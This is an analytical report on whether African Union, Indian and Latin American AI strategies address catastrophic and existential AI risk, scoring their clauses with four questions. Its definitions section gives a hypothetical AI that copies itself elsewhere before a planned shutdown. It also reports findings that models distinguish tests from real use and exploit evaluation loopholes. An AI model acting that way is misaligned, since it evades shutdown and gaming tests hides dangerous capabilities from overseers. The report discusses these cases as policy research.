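# Frontier and catastrophic AI risk in African Union, Indian and Latin American AI strategies

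## The documents and the risks they are read for

Between 2023 and 2026, the African Union, the government of India and ministers from Latin America and the Caribbean published texts on how they mean to develop and govern artificial intelligence (AI). About two-fifths of the world's people live in these countries. The texts are mostly about development, covering topics such as farming, health care, jobs, local languages and access to computing power. Over the same years, many AI scientists and some of the companies that build the most advanced systems warned of catastrophic risks, including AI that helps an attacker make a biological weapon and AI that its operators can no longer stop. People disagree about whether the African, Indian and Latin American texts deal with those risks.

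Some of the dispute is about what "safety" means. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote in a foreword to Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* that for India and the Global South "AI safety is closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness". Safety in his sense appears throughout these texts, but they contain far less about preventing mass death, which is what others mean by the word. Two readers can therefore agree on what every clause means and still disagree about how much the texts address safety.

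### The risk terms

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing governments have to a shared reference on these risks. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts guided the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including Brazil, Chile, India, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated members to a panel that commented on the draft. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the Report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A nomination is therefore not evidence that a government agrees with the Report.

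Bengio and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks in different contexts, such as producing text, images or computer code. *Frontier AI* is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and only a small number of developers build it. The systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025 were frontier AI that year, but systems lose the label when more capable ones appear. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's information technology ministry, describes the same concentration in his foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), writing that a few global players hold the computing power, data and models.

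*Large-scale misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example through biological or chemical weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Large-scale misuse is narrower than the Report's category of "malicious use", which also includes scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. India's drafting committee illustrates malicious use with deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people) in its overview of AI risks, so the phrase does not by itself show that a government had weapons in mind.

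*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. In a hypothetical case, a company gives an AI system wide access to its computers, the system copies itself to machines elsewhere before a planned shutdown, and the engineers cannot find all the copies. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability. heise online's news summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*, highlights their concern that autonomous systems make it harder for people to step in and limit damage. Bengio and colleagues also found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous capability before release. Other writers and lawmakers define the term's boundaries differently, and no definition is generally accepted.

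*Catastrophic risk* is defined by the size of the harm, not by a cause such as misuse or loss of control. It is the possibility of sudden or irreversible harm on a scale that overwhelms a country's, or the world's, ability to cope. An AI-assisted cyberattack that left a country without electricity and running water for months would qualify. *Existential risk* is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or permanently destroys its prospects. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be existential, as would a worldwide loss of control that people could never reverse, but a pandemic that killed one person in twenty would be catastrophic but not existential. The Report uses neither adjective in its chapter headings and sorts risks by cause into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last covering effects on jobs and on human autonomy.

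Bengio and colleagues also restricted the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, to complement other assessments such as the one by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. They left out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had discussed. Some of these are among the topics these governments had written most about. Bias, privacy and copyright, for example, are three of the risks in the executive summary of the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024).

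### The documents

This report relies mainly on six texts. They are the African Union's strategy, India's Guidelines and four declarations by ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean. The declarations are the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) and the Santo Domingo Declaration, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development summarises in its policy database (the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026)). The table below refers repeatedly to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean.

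| Text | Who adopted it | Who supported the work | Length | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African Union strategy, July 2024 | The Union's Executive Council, meeting in Accra | UNESCO | 63 pages | Recommendations, mainly to member states |
| *India AI Governance Guidelines*, November 2025 | India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which released its committee's text | A committee from government, academia and industry | Four parts, with glossary and annexures | Voluntary; existing laws apply alongside |
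| *Declaración de Santiago*, October 2023 | Ministers and senior officials of 20 countries | UNESCO and CAF | 4 pages | Political commitment |
| *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias*, August 2024 | Ministers and senior officials of 17 countries | UNESCO, CAF, the European Union and three regional bodies | At least 4 pages | Political commitment |
| *Declaración de Montevideo*, October 2024 | Ministers and senior officials of 15 to 20 countries | UNESCO and CAF | About 3 pages | Political commitment, with a roadmap |
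| Santo Domingo Declaration, June 2026 | Delegations of more than 20 countries | UNESCO and CAF | No page count in the OECD entry | Political commitment, with a 12-month roadmap |

Readers can conclude more from an omission in the African Union's 63-page document than from one in a three-page ministerial document, which has room for few subjects.

The signatories change from summit to summit, so a "Latin American position" on AI is the position of the governments that attended. Portus lists 20 countries for Santiago, and InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the same number. For Montevideo, the OECD's entry *Declaración de Santiago* names 15 countries, while *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024), from the Dominican Republic's Diario Digital, gives 20. The OECD introduces its list with "include", so it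 may be partial. On these lists, ten countries took part in all of the first three summits: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Mexico is missing from the Cartagena list and Argentina from the Montevideo list. For Santo Domingo, SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) reports more than 20 countries without listing them.

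"Support" in the table means money, staff time or organising a summit, and does not show who wrote which sentence. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credited UNESCO with technical and financial support. The adopted version credits it with technical support and lists several UNESCO staff as contributors, alongside officials from African Union bodies and regional economic communities. At Cartagena the three regional bodies were the Inter-American Development Bank, the Organization of American States and the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC). Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph thanking them, saying that some of the organisations do not represent every country in the region.

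Khaitan & Co's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's briefing, traces India's text to a 2023 sub-committee, whose draft drew more than 2,500 public submissions when the ministry published it in early 2025. The ministry then formed a new drafting committee in July 2025. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras chaired it, according to Gandhi's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines*, and the ministry released the result on 5 November. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary, says the guidelines were released at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, which can wrongly suggest a second edition.

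Several of the texts build on UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out values, principles and policy actions for the whole life of an AI system, and governments carry it out voluntarily. UNESCO supplies tools with it, including a questionnaire for measuring a country's readiness. The ministers at Santiago took the Recommendation as their main reference.

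### Different texts with the same names

Two declarations carry Santiago's name and at least four carry Montevideo's, so a citation without a date can lead to the wrong one.

The other Santiago text is ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024). Delegates to a regional conference on the information society agreed it on 7 and 8 November 2024 to adopt the eLAC2026 digital agenda. AI is one of its many themes, alongside rural internet access, digital trade and online public services.

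A Montevideo statement by researchers, dated 10 March 2023, is easily confused with the ministers' declaration of a year and a half later. The researchers presented it at Khipu, a Latin American AI meeting held from 6 to 10 March at the University of the Republic's engineering faculty (Khipu, 2025). According to Mediabanco, more than 100 specialists from Latin America and elsewhere signed it. Its opening, quoted in El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023), sets the productive potential of AI against the risks of its unreflective growth. According to Fundación Vía Libre (2023), the researchers asked governments and companies to put AI at the service of people and to assess its risks so that it does not reinforce stereotypes or deepen inequality. No government signed the statement, but two footnotes in the ministers' *Declaración de Santiago* cite it as the basis for passages on local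 cultures and on stereotypes.

ECLAC's *Montevideo declaration. Building together in the digital age* (2022) is older still, dating from November of that year. The newest document is a parliamentarians' declaration annexed to the Internet Governance Forum's *Fourth Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026), after a meeting in Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies on 24 March 2026.

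### Why none of the six texts binds a developer

A law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, usually with a penalty. A strategy is a plan with goals and tasks, and it changes little until someone passes the budget or statute it calls for. A guideline is advice. A declaration records what several governments agreed to say and do, and a government that ignores a declaration it signed faces political consequences at most.

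The African Union's Executive Council represents 55 member states, and in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, Akana and King'ori expect its decision to guide the countries that write national rules. Amani Abou-Zeid, the commissioner responsible, urges governments to speed up the strategy's "domestication", which means turning it into national policy. The call for action asks companies to fund AI solutions and to help build datasets, computing capacity and skills, but gives them no safety duty. The OECD's entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) describes a schedule from 2025 to 2030, with a review in 2027.

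India's drafting committee advised against a separate AI law for now. It concluded that one "is not needed given the current assessment of risks", because laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime already apply to many uses of AI. It also recommended voluntary measures, some of which may become mandatory as the industry matures, and left the drafting of new laws to the long term. A junior minister, Jitin Prasada, went further in December 2025. According to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), he told the upper house of parliament that the Guidelines do not permit unrestricted deployment of high-risk systems. That can be true only where another law restricts them, since current voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability", as the government's own Press Information Bureau concedes.

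The Latin American and Caribbean ministers promised even less. They agreed in Santiago to begin analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks. In Montevideo they approved a roadmap but stressed each country's power to set policy according to its own interests. The 2026 roadmap commits governments to work such as a regional group of disinformation specialists, a rapid-response playbook and an open online course.

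A company training a frontier model could therefore ignore all six texts without breaching any of them, though it would still have to obey the ordinary law of each country where it does business. Much of the world is in a similar position. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. A non-binding text can still commit a government to drafting such a law, funding a body that tests AI systems, or raising the subject with the countries where the developers are.

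## How to tell whether a policy text addresses catastrophic risk

A policy text can mention catastrophic risk without describing a specific risk or requiring any action. For example, the preface to a national strategy might only use the phrase "catastrophic risks". If a later paragraph explains that a future AI model could help a small group make a dangerous pathogen, the strategy describes a risk, but it doesn't address that risk with action unless it also includes a measure such as instructing a national laboratory to test models for that ability. A strategy could order those tests without using the word "catastrophic", and someone who searched only for that word would wrongly conclude that the strategy ignored the subject.

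### The four questions

The later sections ask four questions about each text. The questions are this reference's own test and do not come from a published study.

1. Do the authors name the risk?
2. Do they explain it, by describing how the harm would come about or how large it would be?
3. Do they attach a measure, such as a test, a reporting duty, a research programme or a negotiation?
4. Do they make a body responsible for that measure?

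The questions apply to one risk at a time, because a government can have a detailed plan against cyberattacks and nothing on loss of control. A synonym counts as naming the risk if its meaning is clear, so "AI that people can no longer shut down" counts for loss of control, but "the risks of AI" is too vague. A measure counts only if it addresses the risk in question, so a privacy audit does not count for biological weapons. Every yes is based on a clause that readers can look up, and a no means only that the text has no such clause. Officials may still worry about the risk or deal with it under another law.

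The position of a clause also matters. Declarations usually open with a preamble, which gives background and motives, followed by operative text, in which the parties decide, order or recommend something. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, by Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, describes a collection of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The archive's coders, who label each document by topic, are instructed to consider only the operative text. The four questions can be answered less strictly, since a preamble is enough for a yes to the first two, but a measure and a responsible body have to appear in the operative text.

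Two published scales work in a similar way. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, one analyst's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a document 0 for not mentioning a risk, 1 for mentioning it in a preamble or in principles, 2 for specific provisions, and 3 for provisions backed by audits, penalties, licensing or an oversight body. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses three levels: no mention, a brief mention without measures, and measures with clear procedures. Both scales produce a single score, which is easy to average, but neither gives separate credit for explaining a risk. The first scale would also do little to distinguish the six main texts, because none of them binds a developer and the analyst gave no voluntary framework a 3 on any risk.

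### The Montevideo Declaration, word by word

The ministers' 2024 declaration is short enough to count by hand. The English version, *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), has about 1,150 words.

| Word | Count | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| risk, risks | 2 | Both plural, both in the preamble |
| safety | 1 | In the preamble, in the list "ethics, safety and equity" |
| ethics | 8 | Seven times inside names, once in the same list |
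| control | 0 | |
| catastrophic | 0 | |
| existential | 0 | |

The word "ethics" appears eight times and "safety" once, but seven of the eight uses of "ethics" are in the names of the summit, its working group and UNESCO's Recommendation. Outside those names, each word appears once. The ministers also write of "building an ethical AI" and of implementing AI "ethically", so the text still has more ethics vocabulary than safety vocabulary, but the gap is much smaller than the raw count suggests.

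The two sentences about risks are general. In one, the ministers promote international cooperation to increase the benefits of AI and mitigate its risks, "particularly in the enjoyment of human rights". In the other, they want AI governance to take into account "current and potential risks and adverse impacts" at every stage of a system's life. "Potential risks" could include a catastrophe, but nothing in the sentence shows that the ministers had one in mind, so the answer to all four questions is no for catastrophic risk.

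The answers are different for risks to human rights. The ministers name these risks but do not explain them, since they give no example of a right that AI might damage. They approve a roadmap whose five priority areas include protecting vulnerable groups, which is at least a partial measure. They also assign a working group to coordinate the roadmap, led by Uruguay and with UNESCO and CAF as its technical secretary. The three-page declaration does not name catastrophic risks or provide any measure or responsible body for them. These answers cover only the declaration, as the roadmap is a separate document.

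Coders who followed Arnold and colleagues' rule would find even less, because "risks" and "safety" occur only before "RESOLVE", the word that begins the operative text.

### How word counts mislead

A whole-word search for "risk" in the Montevideo text finds nothing, because the word appears only twice, both times as "risks". Searching for the word stem finds both uses but still misses synonyms. The ministers wrote "adverse impacts" where others might have written "harms", and a drafter worried about catastrophe could write "irreversible damage" or "threats to humanity".

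Some search terms produce false matches. "Control" can refer to people's control over their personal data, export controls or quality control in a factory. "Human control" may only mean a person's right to have an official review an automated decision. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) report in *Worldwide AI ethics* that an earlier review by Fjeld and colleagues found "human control of technology" in 69% of 36 documents. That figure does not measure how many of the documents express concern about an AI system that nobody could stop. India's Guidelines do have provisions on loss of control, but counting uses of the word "control" would not distinguish them from these other meanings.

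Translation causes a related problem. Spanish has one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security, so a translator's choice of English word can determine whether a passage seems to be about AI accidents or about hackers and armies. Corrêa and colleagues combined reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness into a single principle and found it in 78% of the documents they reviewed. That figure could include documents in which a government promised only to protect its databases from intruders.

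Wording that suggests concern about risk can also appear in a sentence that makes the opposite point. India's drafting committee used the word "risks" when it concluded that the country did not need a separate AI law for now. An African Union text from around 2017 calls AI "the last invention of humanity". Turobov (2025), in *Strategic paradox*, counts this phrase among the Union's early "grand proclamations" about what AI would achieve, although it sounds like a warning of extinction.

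Differences in length also distort word counts. The African Union's strategy fills 63 pages. If a page holds 400 words, the strategy would need about 44 uses of "risks" to match the rate in the Montevideo text, which has two. Analysts can correct for this by dividing by length, but a single clause in a long document then gets a very low score. The strategy's one clause on existential risk would come out at 0.04 mentions per thousand words. That number does not show whether the clause commits anyone to anything. A single clause ordering a regulator to investigate every loss-of-control incident would matter more than twenty uses of "catastrophic" in a minister's foreword.

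### Studies of larger collections

Researchers comparing hundreds of documents cannot read each one this closely, so they have coders or a language model sort the documents into categories. The largest such project is the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses a language model to classify the documents in CSET's AGORA archive by the risks they cover. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) presented the pilot version in October 2025, which covered more than 950 documents, and an April 2026 update covered more than 1,000.

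| Study | Documents and period | Languages | Coding and agreement | Africa, India and Latin America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turobov | 99 African Union documents and statements, 2017–2024 | Not given | No coding scheme or agreement figure | African Union only |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 guidelines, nearly two-thirds from 2017–2019 | English, French, German, Portuguese, Spanish | People, with one reviewer rechecking everything; no agreement figure | Africa 1, India 1, Latin America 7 |
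| Arnold and colleagues | 168 instruments by July 2024, mostly from 2021 or later | Mainly English | Pairs of people; average agreement 0.83 | None named; 140 are US federal |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over 1,000 documents, as of 23 March 2026 | Mainly English | Language model, compared with human reviewers on six documents; validation study under way | No breakdown; most are from the US |
| *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* | 21 prominent instruments | Not given | One person; no agreement figure | No breakdown |

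Corrêa and colleagues come closest to measuring how many guidelines focus on long-term risk. They sorted each guideline by the kind of danger that motivated it and put 47% in a short-term category, which covers problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Only about 2%, or three documents, were mainly about long-term dangers such as superintelligent AI or human extinction. The other 52% went into a mixed category, which a document could enter by discussing any of several issues, including existential risk, autonomous weapons, interference in elections, environmental sustainability and lost jobs. Because a guideline about retraining factory workers could be in the same category as one about extinction, the 52% figure doesn't show how many guidelines address either subject.

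*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* gives a more direct figure. Long-term and existential risk averaged 0.67 out of 3 across the 21 instruments, which is below the level of a mention. Across all eight risk areas, 58% of the scores were 0 and 30% were 1. Loss of control falls mostly under "alignment and control", where the European Union's AI Act, a binding law, scored 1.3 and the AI developer Anthropic's own safety policy scored 2.3. One person made all these judgements, so the decimals are not very reliable, but the general pattern is useful for comparison. If that pattern is right, government texts that omit catastrophic risk, or mention it without acting on it, are common worldwide, not peculiar to Africa, India or Latin America.

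Hung and colleagues found something similar in the United States. They analysed the coding of 684 enacted and proposed federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 2026. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it a few sentences at most. For nearly all of the 24 risk categories, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned the risk set out measures in detail. They warn that thin coverage does not prove weak protection, because general laws outside their collection may apply.

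The headline results from the full MIT map contain no figure for catastrophic risk. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the most widely covered risks include attacks on AI systems, unreliable performance, privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered include the welfare of AI systems, environmental harm and dangers from interactions between AI systems. Neither list includes loss of control or weapons of mass destruction.

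The map also shows how a language model can misread policy documents. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains that the team chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. That is a small trial for a collection of a thousand documents. The model later placed "governance failure" among the most covered risks, but a note on the Initiative's *AI Governance Map* page withdraws that result because the model had not interpreted the category well enough. The researchers also found that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely contains language about governance. The Montevideo ministers' declaration uses the word "governance" six times, so the model is likely to make this error when classifying it.

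Human coders make mistakes too. Arnold and colleagues had two separate pairs of coders decide which of 77 topics applied to each of 21 documents. The pairs' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect, but it was only 0.43 on the worst topic, even though the coders had written definitions and examples. Nobody has tested how well readers agree on the four questions, and two careful readers could differ over whether a vague clause counts as an explanation or a measure.

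Work on Africa is more recent but less precise about catastrophic risk. Turobov lists "existential threats" among the subjects of the African Union's AI documents but doesn't say how many documents raise them, and most of his 99 texts are broader digital policies or communiqués. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) covers 35 African speeches and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with the strategies of twelve countries and the African Union. It finds that development is a theme in every country, while attention to AI safety is uneven and mostly about near-term risks. Its "safety" rating for national strategies measures the prominence of ethics, governance and risk management, so South Africa's "medium" doesn't show whether its strategy addresses loss of control or weapons.

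No study in the table covers the African Union, India and Latin America in depth. Igarapé Institute and New America's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Efforts in the Global South* (2024) draws on more than 470 laws, policies and standards, but focuses on where safety policies come from and how they differ between regions. Only Corrêa and colleagues report documents from all three places, and only nine of their 200 documents come from there. They attribute the low number to their own language limits, a lack of representative databases and not knowing where to look. One of their two main sources, AlgorithmWatch's inventory of 167 guidelines, listed no document produced in Latin America and only two from southern Africa and southern Asia, according to a later version of *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2024). The original review appeared on 13 October 2023, ten days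 before the ministers met in Santiago, so it could not have included any of the six texts.

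## Existential risk in the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

The word "existential" appears once in the African Union's strategy, on page 58, in a list of recommendations for strengthening Africa's part in international meetings about AI. The chapter on risks has no entry for catastrophic risk. Three other provisions might apply to the most capable AI systems: research on long-term risks, rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems", and an ethics board that would review large new systems.

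### The four classes of risk

In just over a page, Section 1.4.2 of the Continental AI Strategy lists what the strategy calls the main risks of AI in Africa, with ten entries in four classes.

| Class | Entries |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use and electronic waste (a single entry) |
| System-level | Bias and discrimination; privacy and personal data |
| Structural | Gender equality; job displacement; the AI divide; intellectual property |
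| Risks to African values | Social cohesion; democracy and human rights; indigenous knowledge and cultural heritage |

The two "system-level" entries cover systems that learn from biased data or operate where discrimination is already common, and systems that collect large amounts of personal data. Neither covers systems that malfunction or act in ways their operators did not intend, which the term might seem to include.

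The chapter comes closest to discussing loss of human control over AI in its entry on democracy. There the Continental AI Strategy warns that AI developed outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty, Pan-African values and civil liberties, but its concern is foreign control of the technology.

Some of the ten risks could be catastrophic in an extreme form. Climate change can overwhelm a country, and a community that loses its traditional knowledge may never recover it. However, the Continental AI Strategy describes AI as one contributor to emissions and as a technology that may marginalise indigenous communities. It doesn't describe a sudden breakdown, mass deaths or a harm too large for a country to manage. The strategy presents the ten as the main risks, so others may have been considered and judged less important for Africa.

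### Searching for loss of control under other names

The strategy does not use the terms "loss of control", "catastrophic", "extinction", "superintelligence" or "irreversible". The word "frontier" appears only in two footnotes, one citing a McKinsey study of productivity and the other giving the web address of a British government paper on frontier AI.

The Continental AI Strategy's closest phrase to loss of control is "maintain human control over AI", in its summary of Resolution 473, which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights adopted in 2021. The Commission called on the Union's member states to keep AI under human control and said that this requirement should become a human rights principle. The Strategy mentions the resolution as background, in a list of earlier African initiatives, and does not repeat the demand in its own recommendations.

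Other near matches turn out to be about different subjects:

- "Alignment" heads a column in a table that matches uses of AI to the Union's long-term development plan, Agenda 2063. In AI safety, the word usually means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend.
- "Loss" refers to jobs, privacy, culture and identity.
- "Pandemics" appear among the global crises that AI might help to solve.
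- "AI overtaking certain human operations" is in the executive summary, where the drafters treat it as a question of legal liability.

The strategy's definition of AI may help explain the gap. It includes systems that can "operate autonomously", but their purpose is to achieve "a set of objectives identified by humans". Many descriptions of loss of control begin with a system pursuing some other objective. The definition does not rule that out, since people can set an objective badly, but the strategy never discusses the possibility.

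### The existential-risk clause

The strategy mentions existential risk in the first recommendation of section 2.4.6.3, on African participation in global AI governance. Under this recommendation, the African Union Commission, the Union's secretariat, is to coordinate and lead Africa's part in global debates on AI governance and on "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

The Continental AI Strategy names existential risk but does not define the term or describe how AI might threaten humanity. The word "planetary" in the same clause is also unclear. It could mean environmental damage or any danger that affects the whole world.

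The answer to the third question, whether the strategy includes a measure, is partly yes. Negotiation can count as a measure, but the Continental AI Strategy tasks the Commission with taking part in debates and doesn't state what outcome it should seek. The answer to the fourth question is yes, because the strategy makes the Commission responsible.

The rest of the section is about increasing African participation in international meetings. The Continental AI Strategy says that most meetings take place in rich countries, that travel is expensive, that Africans often lack information about events, and that some technical discussions are too specialised for the experts available. It also mentions a brain drain. Its proposed remedies include training for diplomats, an online portal listing major events, workshops to agree common African positions, and bids to host global meetings. These would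 be equally useful for negotiations about copyright or data flows.

There is a reasonable case for handling existential risk through diplomacy. The Continental AI Strategy reports that only 30 countries had any of the world's supercomputers in 2023, and it lists the lack of computers powerful enough to train large models among Africa's main barriers. African regulators cannot inspect laboratories in California or Beijing, but African governments can negotiate jointly with the countries that can. The strategy says that AI risks "are also shared globally" and that reducing safety and security risks takes concerted global effort.

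Diplomats need a position to defend. If other governments proposed compulsory safety tests before the release of any frontier model, the Commission would have to decide whether to support the tests, who should run them, and whether African countries should see the results. The strategy contains no position on these questions. The workshops could produce one, but only if somebody put the subject on the agenda and briefed the participants.

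Diplomacy also leaves out domestic preparations that a country could make regardless of where the model was built. A health ministry could plan for an engineered outbreak, and an electricity company could make sure its staff can run the grid without AI. The Continental AI Strategy recommends upgrading national cybersecurity in line with the risks from AI, which would help against some attacks, but it does not link any domestic measure to existential risk.

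### Research, rules and the ethics board

The Continental AI Strategy proposes research on long-term risks in three places. In the Call for Action, a list of tasks near the front, it asks the Commission to conduct African-led research on the short-, medium- and long-term risks of AI to people, societies, economies, labour markets, value systems and "their futures". In the governance chapter, it recommends funding such research through grants, fellowships and university chairs. Another paragraph in that chapter repeats the proposal but covers only "ethical risks".

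A researcher could use one of those fellowships to study loss of control, but the wording would equally cover a study of how automation will change employment over 30 years. "Long-term" describes when a harm might happen, not how severe it would be. An AI-assisted biological attack next year would be a short-term risk and still a catastrophe. The research provision has a measure and a responsible body, but it does not name or explain a catastrophic risk.

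The Call for Action also asks member states to develop "innovative and agile" rules for the "safety and security challenges of advanced and complex AI Systems". This is the only provision that asks governments to regulate AI because of how capable it is. However, the Continental AI Strategy does not define "advanced" or "complex". Some laws elsewhere set a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model, but the Strategy sets none, so a government could apply the clause to a frontier model or to a hospital's diagnostic software. The detailed chapters do not return to the clause. The chapter on public services mentions "advanced AI technologies" as something governments should get from private companies.

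The ethics board is the most specific of the three proposals. An independent regional board would review applications from research groups seeking to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. The review would take place before development begins, and few provisions in the six texts would intervene so early.

The text doesn't specify whether groups must apply to the board, what the board should look for, or whether it could refuse permission. A university in Nairobi planning a large language model for East African languages might well apply, but a company in the United States planning a frontier model would have no obvious reason to, even if millions of Africans later used it. The board would therefore probably see African projects and miss the systems most likely to cause a catastrophe, which would be built elsewhere.

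Procurement rules could cover some of those foreign systems, because a government can refuse to buy a product that fails its standards. The Continental AI Strategy recommends standards for public procurement, but their stated aim is "fair, just and inclusive" AI. It also recommends public registers of the AI systems in use and any incidents involving them, and rewards for citizens who find serious problems through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Governments could use both the registers and the rewards for catastrophic risks, although the strategy proposes them for bias and other "high-risk issues".

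### The safety bodies

Section 2.4.4.2, on safety and security, adds three proposals: an expert group on AI's impact on peace and security, a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and an annual conference on the same subject. The expert group's remit comes closest to addressing a catastrophic risk, because the section also warns that faulty AI predictions could escalate a military conflict.

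The centre would analyse risks in digital space and risks to political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. Part of its work might concern large-scale misuse, since an attack on infrastructure could be catastrophic. AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI systems and advise governments on their risks. The centre would differ from them because the Continental AI Strategy calls for analysis and does not mention testing models.

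The executive summary also promises technical standards for the safety and security of AI systems across the continent, but Section 2.4.4.2 does not include a task for writing them.

The table applies the four questions to all seven provisions, for catastrophic risk only.

| Provision | Named? | Explained? | Measure? | Body responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global debates on existential risk | Yes | No | Diplomacy, with no stated aim | Commission |
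| Research on long-term risks | No | No | Research, risks unspecified | Commission |
| Rules for "advanced and complex" systems | No | No | Regulation, dangers unspecified | Member states |
| Ethics board | No | No | Review before development, criteria unspecified | The board, once it exists |
| Expert group on peace and security | Partly, as military escalation | Briefly | Assessment | Commission |
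| Centre of excellence | Partly, as risks to infrastructure | No | Analysis | The centre, once somebody designates it |
| Annual conference | No | No | Discussion | Commission |

No row of the table has a clear yes in all four columns. The existential-risk clause names the danger but includes no domestic measure to address it, and the ethics board is a domestic measure that isn't tied to any named danger. One more sentence, telling the board to check new systems for dangerous capabilities or the research chairs to study existential risk, would have given the strategy a basic policy on the subject.

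### What changed between May and July 2024

The African Union's May 2024 draft already contained the phrase about planetary and existential risks. It proposed that a new political bloc, the "African Alliance on AI", lead Africa's part in global debates "and decision-making". By July, the drafters had given this role to the Commission and removed the reference to decision-making.

This strengthened the clause because the Commission already existed, whereas governments would first have had to create the Alliance. It also weakened the clause, because taking part in a debate is a smaller ambition than taking part in a decision. The deletion had a limited effect, because the next recommendation in the adopted text still calls for a greater African contribution to "the decisions that might affect millions". The adopted text also has a high-level coordination mechanism, overseen by the Commission,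 with much the same members as the Alliance.

| Provision | Draft, May 2024 | Adopted text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Four risk classes | Present | Kept, with small changes |
| Existential-risk clause | New Alliance; debates and decisions | Commission; debates only |
| Ethics board | Present | Kept word for word |
| Research on long-term risks | Present, no body named | Commission made responsible |
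| Expert group and annual conference | Present, no body named | Commission made responsible |
| Centre of excellence on safety and security | Present | Kept, still no body named to set it up |
| Rules for "advanced and complex" systems | Absent | Added |
| Knowledge base on AI safety and security | Present | Removed |
| Description of "strong AI" | In an annex | Removed |

Most of the gains come from the Call for Action, which the drafters added after May. It contains the clause on advanced systems and makes the Commission responsible for work that had not been assigned to anyone.

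The annex on "strong AI" described a system that could perform the full range of human cognitive tasks, and noted that none existed yet. It was the only place the draft described AI as capable as a person. The draft did not link such a system to any risk, so removing the annex did not remove a warning, though it did remove a definition that might have been useful in a discussion of loss of control.

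The drafters also cut a remark from the media literacy chapter that AI "raises concerns about control", which referred to people's freedom to choose what they read and watch online.

The drafters changed "AI deployment" to "AI development and deployment" in the opening sentence of the risk chapter. The new wording could include dangers that arise while a developer is building a model, but the drafters added no entry for them.

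The revisions did not consistently favour present harms over future ones. The drafters also removed a recommendation for effective regulation of AI surveillance, particularly of groups that defend other people's rights, and replaced it with one on children's online safety. Neither version explains these changes.

### The timetable to 2030 and AUDA-NEPAD's roadmap

The strategy's first phase runs through 2025 and 2026, when every activity is meant to begin, with most attention to governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. The Union would also create an advisory board on AI and designate centres of excellence, including some for research on safety and security. A review follows in 2027, and a second phase, for the "core projects", begins in 2028.

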